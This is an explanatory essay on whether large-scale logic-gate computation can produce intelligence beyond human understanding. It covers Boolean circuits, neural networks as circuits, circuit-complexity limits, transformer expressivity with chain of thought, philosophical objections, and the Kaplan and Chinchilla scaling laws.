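# Can logic gates at large scale produce intelligence beyond human understanding, and would it arrive suddenly?

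## The claim and its three parts: logic gates, scale and suddenness

A digital computer consists of logic gates, small circuits that each turn one or two true-or-false signals into another. Modern artificial intelligence runs on these computers, and for years developers improved it mostly by training larger models on more data with more computation. Some people conclude that enough gates and enough training data will produce an intelligence that humans cannot understand. Some of them add that it will arrive suddenly, with abilities that smaller models did not show.

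The claim has three parts, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of another. Distinguishing them requires some background on logic gates, neural networks, and how developers train and score models.

### From gates to arithmetic

Gates work on bits, which are 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. On a chip, a high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0, and the gates are built from transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. Gates don't have to be made of silicon. *Defining computation*, a chapter of the computer scientist Boaz Barak's textbook, describes logic that runs on water pressure, DNA and marbles rolling through pipes. Gates wired together without loops form a Boolean circuit. Bits enter at one end, each gate passes its output along, and bits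 come out at the other.

NAND gates alone are enough to build every other logic gate. NAND, short for "not and", outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. If both inputs receive the same bit, the gate acts as NOT. Applying that NOT to the output of another NAND gives AND, because the two negations cancel. Inverting both bits before they reach a NAND gives OR, because the output is then 0 only if both bits started as 0. AND and OR gates alone cannot build every other gate, because raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers their output, so no combination of them makes a NOT. *Defining computation* shows that replacing every AND, OR and NOT in a circuit with NANDs at most triples the number of gates.

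AND, OR and NOT gates can together compute every Boolean function, meaning every rule that assigns an output bit to each possible string of input bits. One can write the rule as a table, build a small circuit of ANDs and NOTs for each row whose output is 1, so that the circuit recognises only that row, and then join those circuits with ORs. In *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, Barak proves that a Boolean circuit can compute any function with a fixed number of input and output bits, although some functions need an astronomical number of gates.

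Arithmetic is a function of this kind. A full adder adds three bits, one digit from each of two binary numbers, A and B, and a carry, C, from the column to the right. It takes nine NAND gates. Here is how they compute 1 + 0 + 1.

| Gate | Its two inputs | Output when A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 |
| 2 | A, gate 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B, gate 1 | 1 |
| 4 | gate 2, gate 3 | 1 (A and B differ) |
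| 5 | gate 4, C | 0 |
| 6 | gate 4, gate 5 | 1 |
| 7 | C, gate 5 | 1 |
| 8 | gate 6, gate 7 | 0 (the sum digit) |
| 9 | gate 1, gate 5 | 1 (the new carry) |

The carry and the sum digit together form 10, which is 2 in binary. A chain of 32 of these adders, each passing its carry to the next, uses 288 NAND gates to add two 32-bit numbers. Multiplication works like long multiplication in primary school, with AND gates producing the rows and adders summing them.

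### A neural network as a circuit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes called neurons. Each connection has a strength, its weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

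A common choice of f keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.6. If the last weight were −0.2, the sum would be −0.6 and the output would be 0. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which adds a step called attention that picks out the most relevant parts of the input. Attention also uses operations such as division and exponentials, but it is still arithmetic.

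Computers do arithmetic with logic gates. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so every multiplication and addition is a finite Boolean function. Barak therefore treats a neural network as a Boolean circuit with a different choice of basic gate. A neuron can also act as a logic gate. For example, a neuron with two inputs, each with a weight of −1, is a NAND gate if it outputs 1 whenever the weighted sum is at least −1.

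So one run of a network, from input to output, amounts to a single Boolean circuit. If the model's output is partly random, the random bits are additional inputs. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each word or piece of a word it produces, and needs roughly a thousand gates per operation. The circuit for each word or piece then has about 200 trillion gates. No chip has that many, but a chip reuses its gates, and the circuit counts each use as a separate gate.

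An engineer can explain why each of the adder's nine gates is there. Programmers write the layout of a neural network too, and it is fairly short, but with random weights it outputs gibberish. Everything useful the network does comes from its weights, which nobody chose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the same contrast with ordinary software in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that modern methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than designing a system from scratch.

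### Training, loss and metrics

That process, called training, begins with the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers (chiefly its weights), set to values that are close to random. A program runs the model on an example, measures the error, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would make the error larger or smaller, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

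Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. In this stage the model learns to predict text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

If a text reads "Water boils at 100 degrees" and the model gives the next token, "Celsius", a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, at 0.1 it would be 2.30, and at 1 it would be zero. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model has not seen. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average loss of 1.07. The perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.9, which means that the model did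 about as well as if it had been guessing among 2.9 equally likely tokens each time. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy".

Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right.

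Earlier gains came largely from making models larger and pretraining them on more data with more computation. Since January 2025, according to the same assessment, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov tried to quantify this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov held the base model's loss fixed and tracked the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The score still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, pretraining loss leaves out much of what a finished system can do.

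Scoring a finished system requires a metric, a rule that turns its outputs into a score. Loss is one metric, and it changes only slightly when the system's probabilities change slightly. Exact match, which is common in benchmarks, gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so a long multiplication with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. An ability can therefore be measured only relative to a chosen metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines how much of an ability a series of models has in terms of the models, the distribution of tasks and the metric.

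### Three claims that come bundled together

The gates claim is that some network of logic gates (a Boolean circuit), of a size the physical world allows, could in principle do everything a human mind does, and more. It doesn't cover how anyone would find that circuit. Its natural support is a thesis that Barak discusses in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019), that Boolean circuits capture all feasible computation in the physical world. If that thesis is true, and if a brain is a physical system that computes, logic gates can match it.

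The scale claim holds that, in practice, applying general learning methods with more computation, parameters and data will find such a circuit without any further deep insight. This is often called the strong scaling hypothesis. The narrow version says that larger pretraining runs alone are enough, while the broader version also counts reinforcement learning as a general method. The shift towards post-training counts against the narrow version but does little to weaken the broader one.

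According to the suddenness claim, new abilities appear over a short range, after a long stretch in which they were close to absent.

The three parts of the claim are almost entirely independent. If scale is enough, logic gates must be enough too, because trained models run on gates. But gates could be enough even if scale is not, since the right circuit might exist and training might never find it. Suddenness doesn't depend on either. Abilities could jump in systems that then stall well short of human level, or a machine could surpass every human expert by small, predictable steps.

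People hold different combinations of the three parts, and Pachocki comes close to holding all of them. Yang Liang (2026), reporting on Pachocki's post for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that Pachocki traces most of the abilities nobody foresaw to better prediction in pretraining, ties particular abilities to particular levels of loss, and calls the untuned base model "an alien mind". I say "close" only because loss also falls when researchers invent better training algorithms, so a link between loss and ability does not yet show that scale alone produces the abilities.

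Others accept the claims about gates and scale but reject suddenness. They think abilities grow smoothly and only seem to jump when measured with an all-or-nothing metric. The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun accepts that machines can reach human-level intelligence but doubts that larger language models will get there without a different design. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the claim about gates, arguing that human mathematical understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. One can also reject the claim about scale and still expect sudden progress, since the discovery of a missing idea could change things quickly on existing hardware.

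### Sudden over what?

"Sudden" describes a curve that turns sharply, and a curve needs a horizontal axis. Disputes about AI use at least three.

One way to look for suddenness is across scale. Researchers compare finished models of increasing size or training computation and look for an ability that is near zero in the small models and strong in the large ones. The term "emergent abilities" is usually used in this context.

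Another is the number of steps within a single training run. The standard example is grokking, which researchers have studied closely in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network soon gets its training examples right but still fails on new ones. Much later in training, its score on new examples rises sharply. Zhao explains that the components of the eventual solution can be tracked inside the network before the score rises, so a gradual change underlies the sudden result. Because the model doesn't get bigger during this process, grokking is weak evidence about what the next increase in scale will bring.

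The last sense of "sudden" is sudden in calendar time, which is what most people outside the field have in mind. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described two recent models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, as an inflection point for programming. Willison (2026) wrote that the models had improved incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems suddenly came within reach. This is one experienced user's impression of the models' usefulness, which can change abruptly even when the underlying skill improves gradually. For example, a tool may no longer need constant supervision once its failure rate falls from one in three to one in fifty.

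Progress can be sudden when measured against one quantity, such as time, and gradual when measured against another, such as training computation. For example, an ability might climb from 10% to 90% success over a tenfold increase in training computation. If developers quadruple computation every year and release models continually, the public sees the ability improve over about 20 months. If a single company makes the whole tenfold increase between one release and the next, the same ability seems to the public to appear all at once.

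## Can logic gates compute everything a mind does?

The claim that logic gates could match a human mind doesn't depend on how well current AI works. The usual argument for it has four premises.

1. A human brain is a physical system, and whatever a person works out, writes or says results from physical processes.
2. A computer can calculate those processes accurately enough to reproduce the brain's abilities.
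3. Logic gates can carry out any calculation of a fixed length on a fixed number of bits.
4. The limits on a brain's size, speed and memory come from biology, and circuits don't share them.

The first three premises imply that some circuit can do whatever a human mind does. The fourth implies that another circuit can do more, even if only by running the same process faster or with more memory. Premise 3 is a theorem. Premise 1 is the working assumption of neuroscience, though anyone who believes an immaterial soul does part of the thinking will reject it.

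Premise 2 is harder to establish. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, whereas a circuit works with a fixed number of bits, so a simulation has to round the voltage. But a brain can't rely on differences smaller than its own noise. If the voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and noise shifts it by 0.1 millivolts, ten bits are enough to record it, because they distinguish 1,024 levels. The simulation can use random bits to reproduce the noise.

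Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that the brain is a complex system of a kind that no mathematical model can capture. Small errors in such systems can grow, as they do in weather forecasts, so a simulated brain would soon diverge from the original. This would prevent anyone from predicting what a particular person will say next week, but the argument about gates requires only a circuit with that person's abilities. Two weather simulations can likewise both produce realistic storms even if they disagree about next month's weather.

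Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, defends the more cautious conclusion that nobody knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI can't match human intelligence. Computability is a mathematical notion, so in Rapaport's view only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. Alan Turing gave such a proof for the halting problem, showing that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. No argument that thinking is not computable has won the same general acceptance. However, Rapaport sets physical limits aside, and the lack of a disproof does not prove that AI can match human intelligence.

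### From nerve cells to Turing machines

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts gave the argument an early precise form in 1943, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Their model neuron either fires or doesn't. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired a moment earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. With two excitatory inputs, it is an AND gate if it needs both to fire and an OR gate if it needs only one. An inhibitory input implements NOT. A net of these neurons can therefore evaluate any formula of propositional logic, and a net with loops also has memory, because a signal can keep circulating.

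McCulloch and Pitts also linked their nets to the machine Turing described in 1936. Turing began with a person calculating on paper, who looks at a few symbols at a time, is in one of a limited number of states of mind, and follows a rule about what to write and where to look next. A Turing machine does the same with a tape of symbols and a finite table of rules. McCulloch and Pitts stated that their nets, if given a tape, could compute whatever a Turing machine can. Real neurons are more complicated than the model because they respond to timing, chemistry and graded voltages, so the 1943 paper didn't establish premise 2, but it did show that parts somewhat like neurons are enough for logic.

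In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of behaviour. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, recounts two of Turing's other remarks. One was that electricity can't matter in theory, since Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine was to be entirely mechanical. The other, from a letter of 1951, was that the difference between machine and brain is "largely a quantitative matter", a view close to the claim about scale. In 1955 four researchers proposed the Dartmouth summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it".

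### How many gates would it take?

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions require circuits too large for anyone ever to build. He studied circuits of switches, but his counting argument also works for gates.

1. With n input bits there are 2^n possible inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Three bits give 8 inputs and 256 functions.
2. Take a circuit of s NAND gates and number the gates. Each gate draws its two inputs from the n input bits or from other gates, which gives it at most (n + s)² options. The whole circuit then has at most (n + s)^(2s) possible wirings.
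3. Renumbering the gates doesn't change what a circuit computes, so step 2 counts each circuit about s! times (s! is the number of ways to order s gates). Dividing by s! leaves roughly (e × s)^s circuits when s is much larger than n.
4. There must be at least as many circuits as functions, so (e × s)^s must be at least 2^(2^n). Taking logarithms, s × log₂(e × s) must be at least 2^n. The logarithm is close to n at that size, so s must be about 2^n/n.

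For n = 100, this comes to about 10^28 gates. Circuits half that size can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of 100 bits. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 bits, so almost every way of dividing such images into two classes needs about 10^28 gates.

Useful functions have structure that random ones lack. Adding two 50-bit numbers also takes 100 input bits, yet a chain of full adders does it with 450 NAND gates, because the same small step works in every column. The brain is evidence that what a mind computes also needs far fewer gates than a typical function. If the brain has 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and a simulation must update each one a thousand times a second using a thousand gates per update, a second of thought takes 10^21 gates. That is a ten-millionth of what a typical function of 100 bits requires, even though the eyes alone take in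 far more than 100 bits in that second. The gate count would be much higher if thinking depended on molecular detail inside each cell, and nobody knows how much detail matters.

Most functions need many gates, but mathematicians find it very hard to prove this for any particular function. In April, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) put the highest proven minimum for an explicitly defined function of n bits at about 3.1n gates. The proof of that bound fixes input bits one at a time and counts the gates that become redundant. By October the record was about 3.5n, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). A later bound grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, though only by a small power of log n. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits it to Weis, who built on a result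 from OpenAI.

Progress on algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, went further. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size. (A quantity is polynomial in n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

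Other results of the same period reduced the time needed to solve satisfiability, the famous problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. Zhou describes algorithms that refute many researchers' assumption that this time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. People's intuitions about which functions are hard to compute are evidently unreliable, and no theorem shows that any intellectual task humans perform needs an impractical number of gates.

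Even if a suitable circuit exists, it may be impossible to find. In the halting problem, for example, some circuit gives the right answer for every program up to a fixed length, because there are finitely many such programs and the answers can be wired in. But Turing's proof rules out any general method of producing these circuits for every length. More practically, a modest circuit with a cipher's secret key built in can decrypt messages, but learning that circuit from examples would amount to breaking the cipher. Even a function that takes few gates to compute can be hard to learn, such as parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Training finds only circuits it can reach through small changes that reduce the error.

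### Depth, and what writing out steps adds

A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many operations must happen one after another. A transformer has the same number of layers whether it reads ten words or ten thousand, so in one pass it can go through only a fixed number of consecutive stages.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem: a single pass of a transformer computes only what threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute, a class of problems called TC⁰. A threshold gate outputs 1 when the number of 1s among its inputs reaches a set level or, in another version, stays below a set level. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive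 Power of Transformers*, explain the idea of the proof, which is to replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join these circuits together. Attention averages over many positions, which requires threshold gates but only constant depth. Since the number of layers is also constant, the total depth stays constant.

Given a list of every swap in a shuffle of five cups, a person can find the final arrangement by updating it after each swap. Complexity theorists widely believe that no constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can find it for lists of every length. If similar conjectures hold, a single pass through such a circuit also can't reliably solve systems of linear equations, test satisfiability or work out general plans.

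These limits concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may handle short cases easily. They also depend on unproved conjectures. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still unknown in August 2026 whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design parallel enough to train at massive scale will face similar limits. If so, adding parameters to a fixed number of layers won't remove them.

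But a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass reads the tokens it has already written. If it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, it can perform many more operations in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a model can compute. The table combines their results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

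| Steps written for an input of length n | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading, such as tracking the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

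In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, and each new token records one step. The transformer has no tape, so it must reconstruct the symbol that the machine is currently reading. It adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's position, then retrieves what the machine wrote the last time it was there. Separately, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes T steps can compute any function that has a circuit of size T. A full adder's nine gates would therefore take about nine steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses models that add sequential steps without producing text, by repeating their internal layers.

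All these results concern what some choice of weights could do. The researchers construct the weights in their proofs, and some of the proofs assume an idealised form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that polynomially many passes through a large transformer would probably take too much computation to be practical. Real models also have a maximum text length, whereas the result in the last row of the table requires unlimited room. Kolaitis and Sengupta still see relating the theorems to trained models as a central challenge.

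### Objections about understanding and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the symbols, and passes out answers that readers can't distinguish from a native speaker's. Because the person still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

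A common reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, becoming the whole system, and still not understand a word. The dispute tends to stall there because the two sides have no agreed test for understanding.

Choi argues that the rulebook must contain general rules for arithmetic, because a questioner can ask for the product of any two numbers and no finite list of answers covers them all. Even if conversations had a limited length, a list would be too long to store. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

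Choi then defines a system's "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. By this definition, a system *knows* a subject if its range of outputs can grow without limit while its description stays the same length. Oddly, this means a circuit of logic gates that adds n-bit numbers doesn't know addition, because wider numbers need more gates, whereas a short program that reuses one adder does. Choi makes a good case that the rulebook must generalise. But Searle could accept this and still deny that generalising amounts to understanding, and Choi explicitly leaves consciousness aside.

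Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument isn't an objection to machine performance. If the rulebook were good enough, the room could produce proofs that no mathematician can follow, whether or not anything in it understood them. Searle also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Rapaport replies that some simulations are the real thing, since a program that writes music in the style of Bach does write music. The same is true of programs that write proofs, plans and computer code.

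Objections about consciousness are similarly limited. If having experiences is one of the things a mind does, they challenge the claim that gates can do everything a mind does, but not the narrower claim that gates can produce intelligence beyond human understanding, which is only about performance.

### Objections about performance

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a program can check. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such set, a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules are consistent, they can't prove it, so it is true. Lucas reasoned that a machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some such set of rules, so it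 can't prove its own Gödel statement, but a human can see that the statement is true. Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994.

The best reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the human must know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a mathematician's brain. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic looked sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Years before Lucas wrote, Turing gave another reply. He argued that theorems of this kind apply to machines that never make mistakes, but human mathematicians do make them. The theorems therefore give mathematicians no advantage over a machine that also guesses,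 makes mistakes and corrects them.

If Lucas were right, people could recognise some true statements that no machine could, so his objection bears on the claim about gates. The AI mathematics of 2026 doesn't refute it, since Lucas never denied that a machine could prove whatever follows from its rules. But it suggests that if Gödel's theorem limits machines, the limit isn't low. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof about the permanent came soon after its proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

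Penrose later challenged premise 2, arguing that the brain is physical but uses some process that no computer can calculate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process involves quantum gravity and takes place in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate them, though often very slowly. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons operate over milliseconds. Hameroff and colleagues disputed the calculation. If Penrose's proposal were correct, it would defeat the argument for gates, but no experiment has found a physical process, in the brain or elsewhere, that computes something a Turing machine can't.

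Another objection is that current neural networks have the wrong architecture, however large they become. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, calls them "static function approximators" that can't reorganise their own structure. Bui also argues that the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, addresses the wrong level of abstraction. That criticism has some force, because the theorem, like the counting argument, doesn't show whether training will find the right weights. But Bui distinguishes the computing substrate from how a system organises it, and outlines what genuine machine intelligence would require. The objection therefore challenges the claim about scale but not the claim about gates.

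The results on chain of thought partly answer Bui. A transformer's weights stay fixed while it runs, but it can use the text it writes as memory. With enough steps, it can carry out any procedure a computer can, including one that builds and revises its own data structures. Fixed weights therefore don't make such networks incapable in principle. Bui could still be right that training on ever more data never produces the weights needed.

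## The case that scale is enough

People who hold the strong scaling hypothesis expect that training a large enough network on more data will find the weights that general intelligence requires, though Bui doubts it ever will. The writer Gwern Branwen set out the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. In Branwen's version, once researchers have an architecture that keeps working as it grows, they can "simply train ever larger" networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. The main evidence was GPT-3 itself, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and had much the same design, yet could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed it to have.

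A more modest claim often goes by the same name. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) call it the weak scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as developers use more computation to train a model, its loss on unseen text falls as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by the same factor. This is easy to test by checking whether the loss stays on the curve.

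The strong version of the claim in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's paper is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. This mixes two separate claims, one about scale and one about suddenness.

The weak hypothesis could also be true of systems with no intelligence. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks, in which a point moves at random between linked nodes of a network. The loss still followed scaling laws. So a smooth curve alone is not evidence of intelligence, and getting from the weak hypothesis to the strong one requires a further argument.

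### The 2020 formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they divided each compute budget in the best way between model size and data, the loss L followed a simple formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, and C₀ is a fitted constant of 3.1 × 10^8. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day, 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

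These requirements are steep, but the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. With the same number of parameters, a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That result encouraged people who thought size mattered more than clever design.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended more than five times as many parameters but less than twice as many tokens. Developers followed this advice and built very large models, most of which they trained on about 300 billion tokens.

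### The 2022 formula

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of parameters | Chosen by the developer |
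| D | Number of training tokens | Chosen by the developer |
| E | Loss that would remain for an ideal predictor | 1.69 |
| A and α | Size of the penalty for having too few parameters, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B and β | Size of the penalty for having too little data, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, so the data penalty is 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

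Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training this model, which they called Chinchilla, and comparing it with an earlier model called Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the two models used similar amounts of compute. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. As expected, Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, despite being a quarter of the size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

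### What later work changed

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the 2020 error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate on a schedule over the course of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so readings taken partway through made training on less data look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) attributes another part of the disagreement to whether researchers counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

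The 2022 formula had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow, since intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

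In the new fit, E rises to 1.82 and β to 0.37. Chinchilla's predicted loss barely changes, from 1.94 to 1.97, but the part of it that better training could remove shrinks by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16.

The practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter held up. The original formula implied about 70, which contradicted the team's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues got about 20, consistent with those methods and with Chinchilla. Schaeffer and colleagues then found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 under every reading.

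Developers have since moved well past that ratio. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). That is more than 200 tokens per parameter. This is consistent with the rule, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer costs less to run, which also matters to a company with millions of users.

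Long-range forecasts are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other versions of the scaling-law formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better software for fitting the formula narrows the range, but in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. Scaling-law forecasts of the loss a vastly larger model will reach should therefore give a wide range.

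### The bitter lesson

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show that a model will be intelligent. One argument for inferring intelligence from such a forecast comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a pattern in seventy years of research. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped until computers became faster and a more general method, based on search or learning, overtook it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

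Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the basic methods behind neural networks existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, when researchers had much larger datasets and graphics chips that could process data in parallel.

This is good evidence about which kind of method to pursue, but weaker evidence about how far that method will go. Chess programs became superhuman at chess without becoming able to do anything else. The examples are also problems that researchers had solved, or nearly solved, by the time Sutton wrote, and a list of successes can't show how many problems more compute would fail to solve. People also had to invent the general methods, and no amount of hardware alone would have produced the transformer, which dates from 2017. Branwen's version allows for this because it starts only once researchers have an architecture that scales, which leaves the dispute over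 whether they already have the right one.

### The argument from compression

The other argument starts from Claude Shannon's result that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. If a predictor gives the next token a probability p, a good code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Loss is the same quantity in different units, so Chinchilla's 1.94 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token. Pachocki accordingly describes pretraining as training a compressor.

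The best way to compress varied data, on this argument, is to find whatever produced it. Suppose the training text contains many sums. A table of all sums of two four-digit numbers has 100 million entries, but a chain of 14 full adders, built from 126 NAND gates, can compute every one of them. A network with limited room that must predict sums it has never seen does better by learning to add than by memorizing a table. In a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, applied this to text in general, arguing that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands what in the world produced that token.

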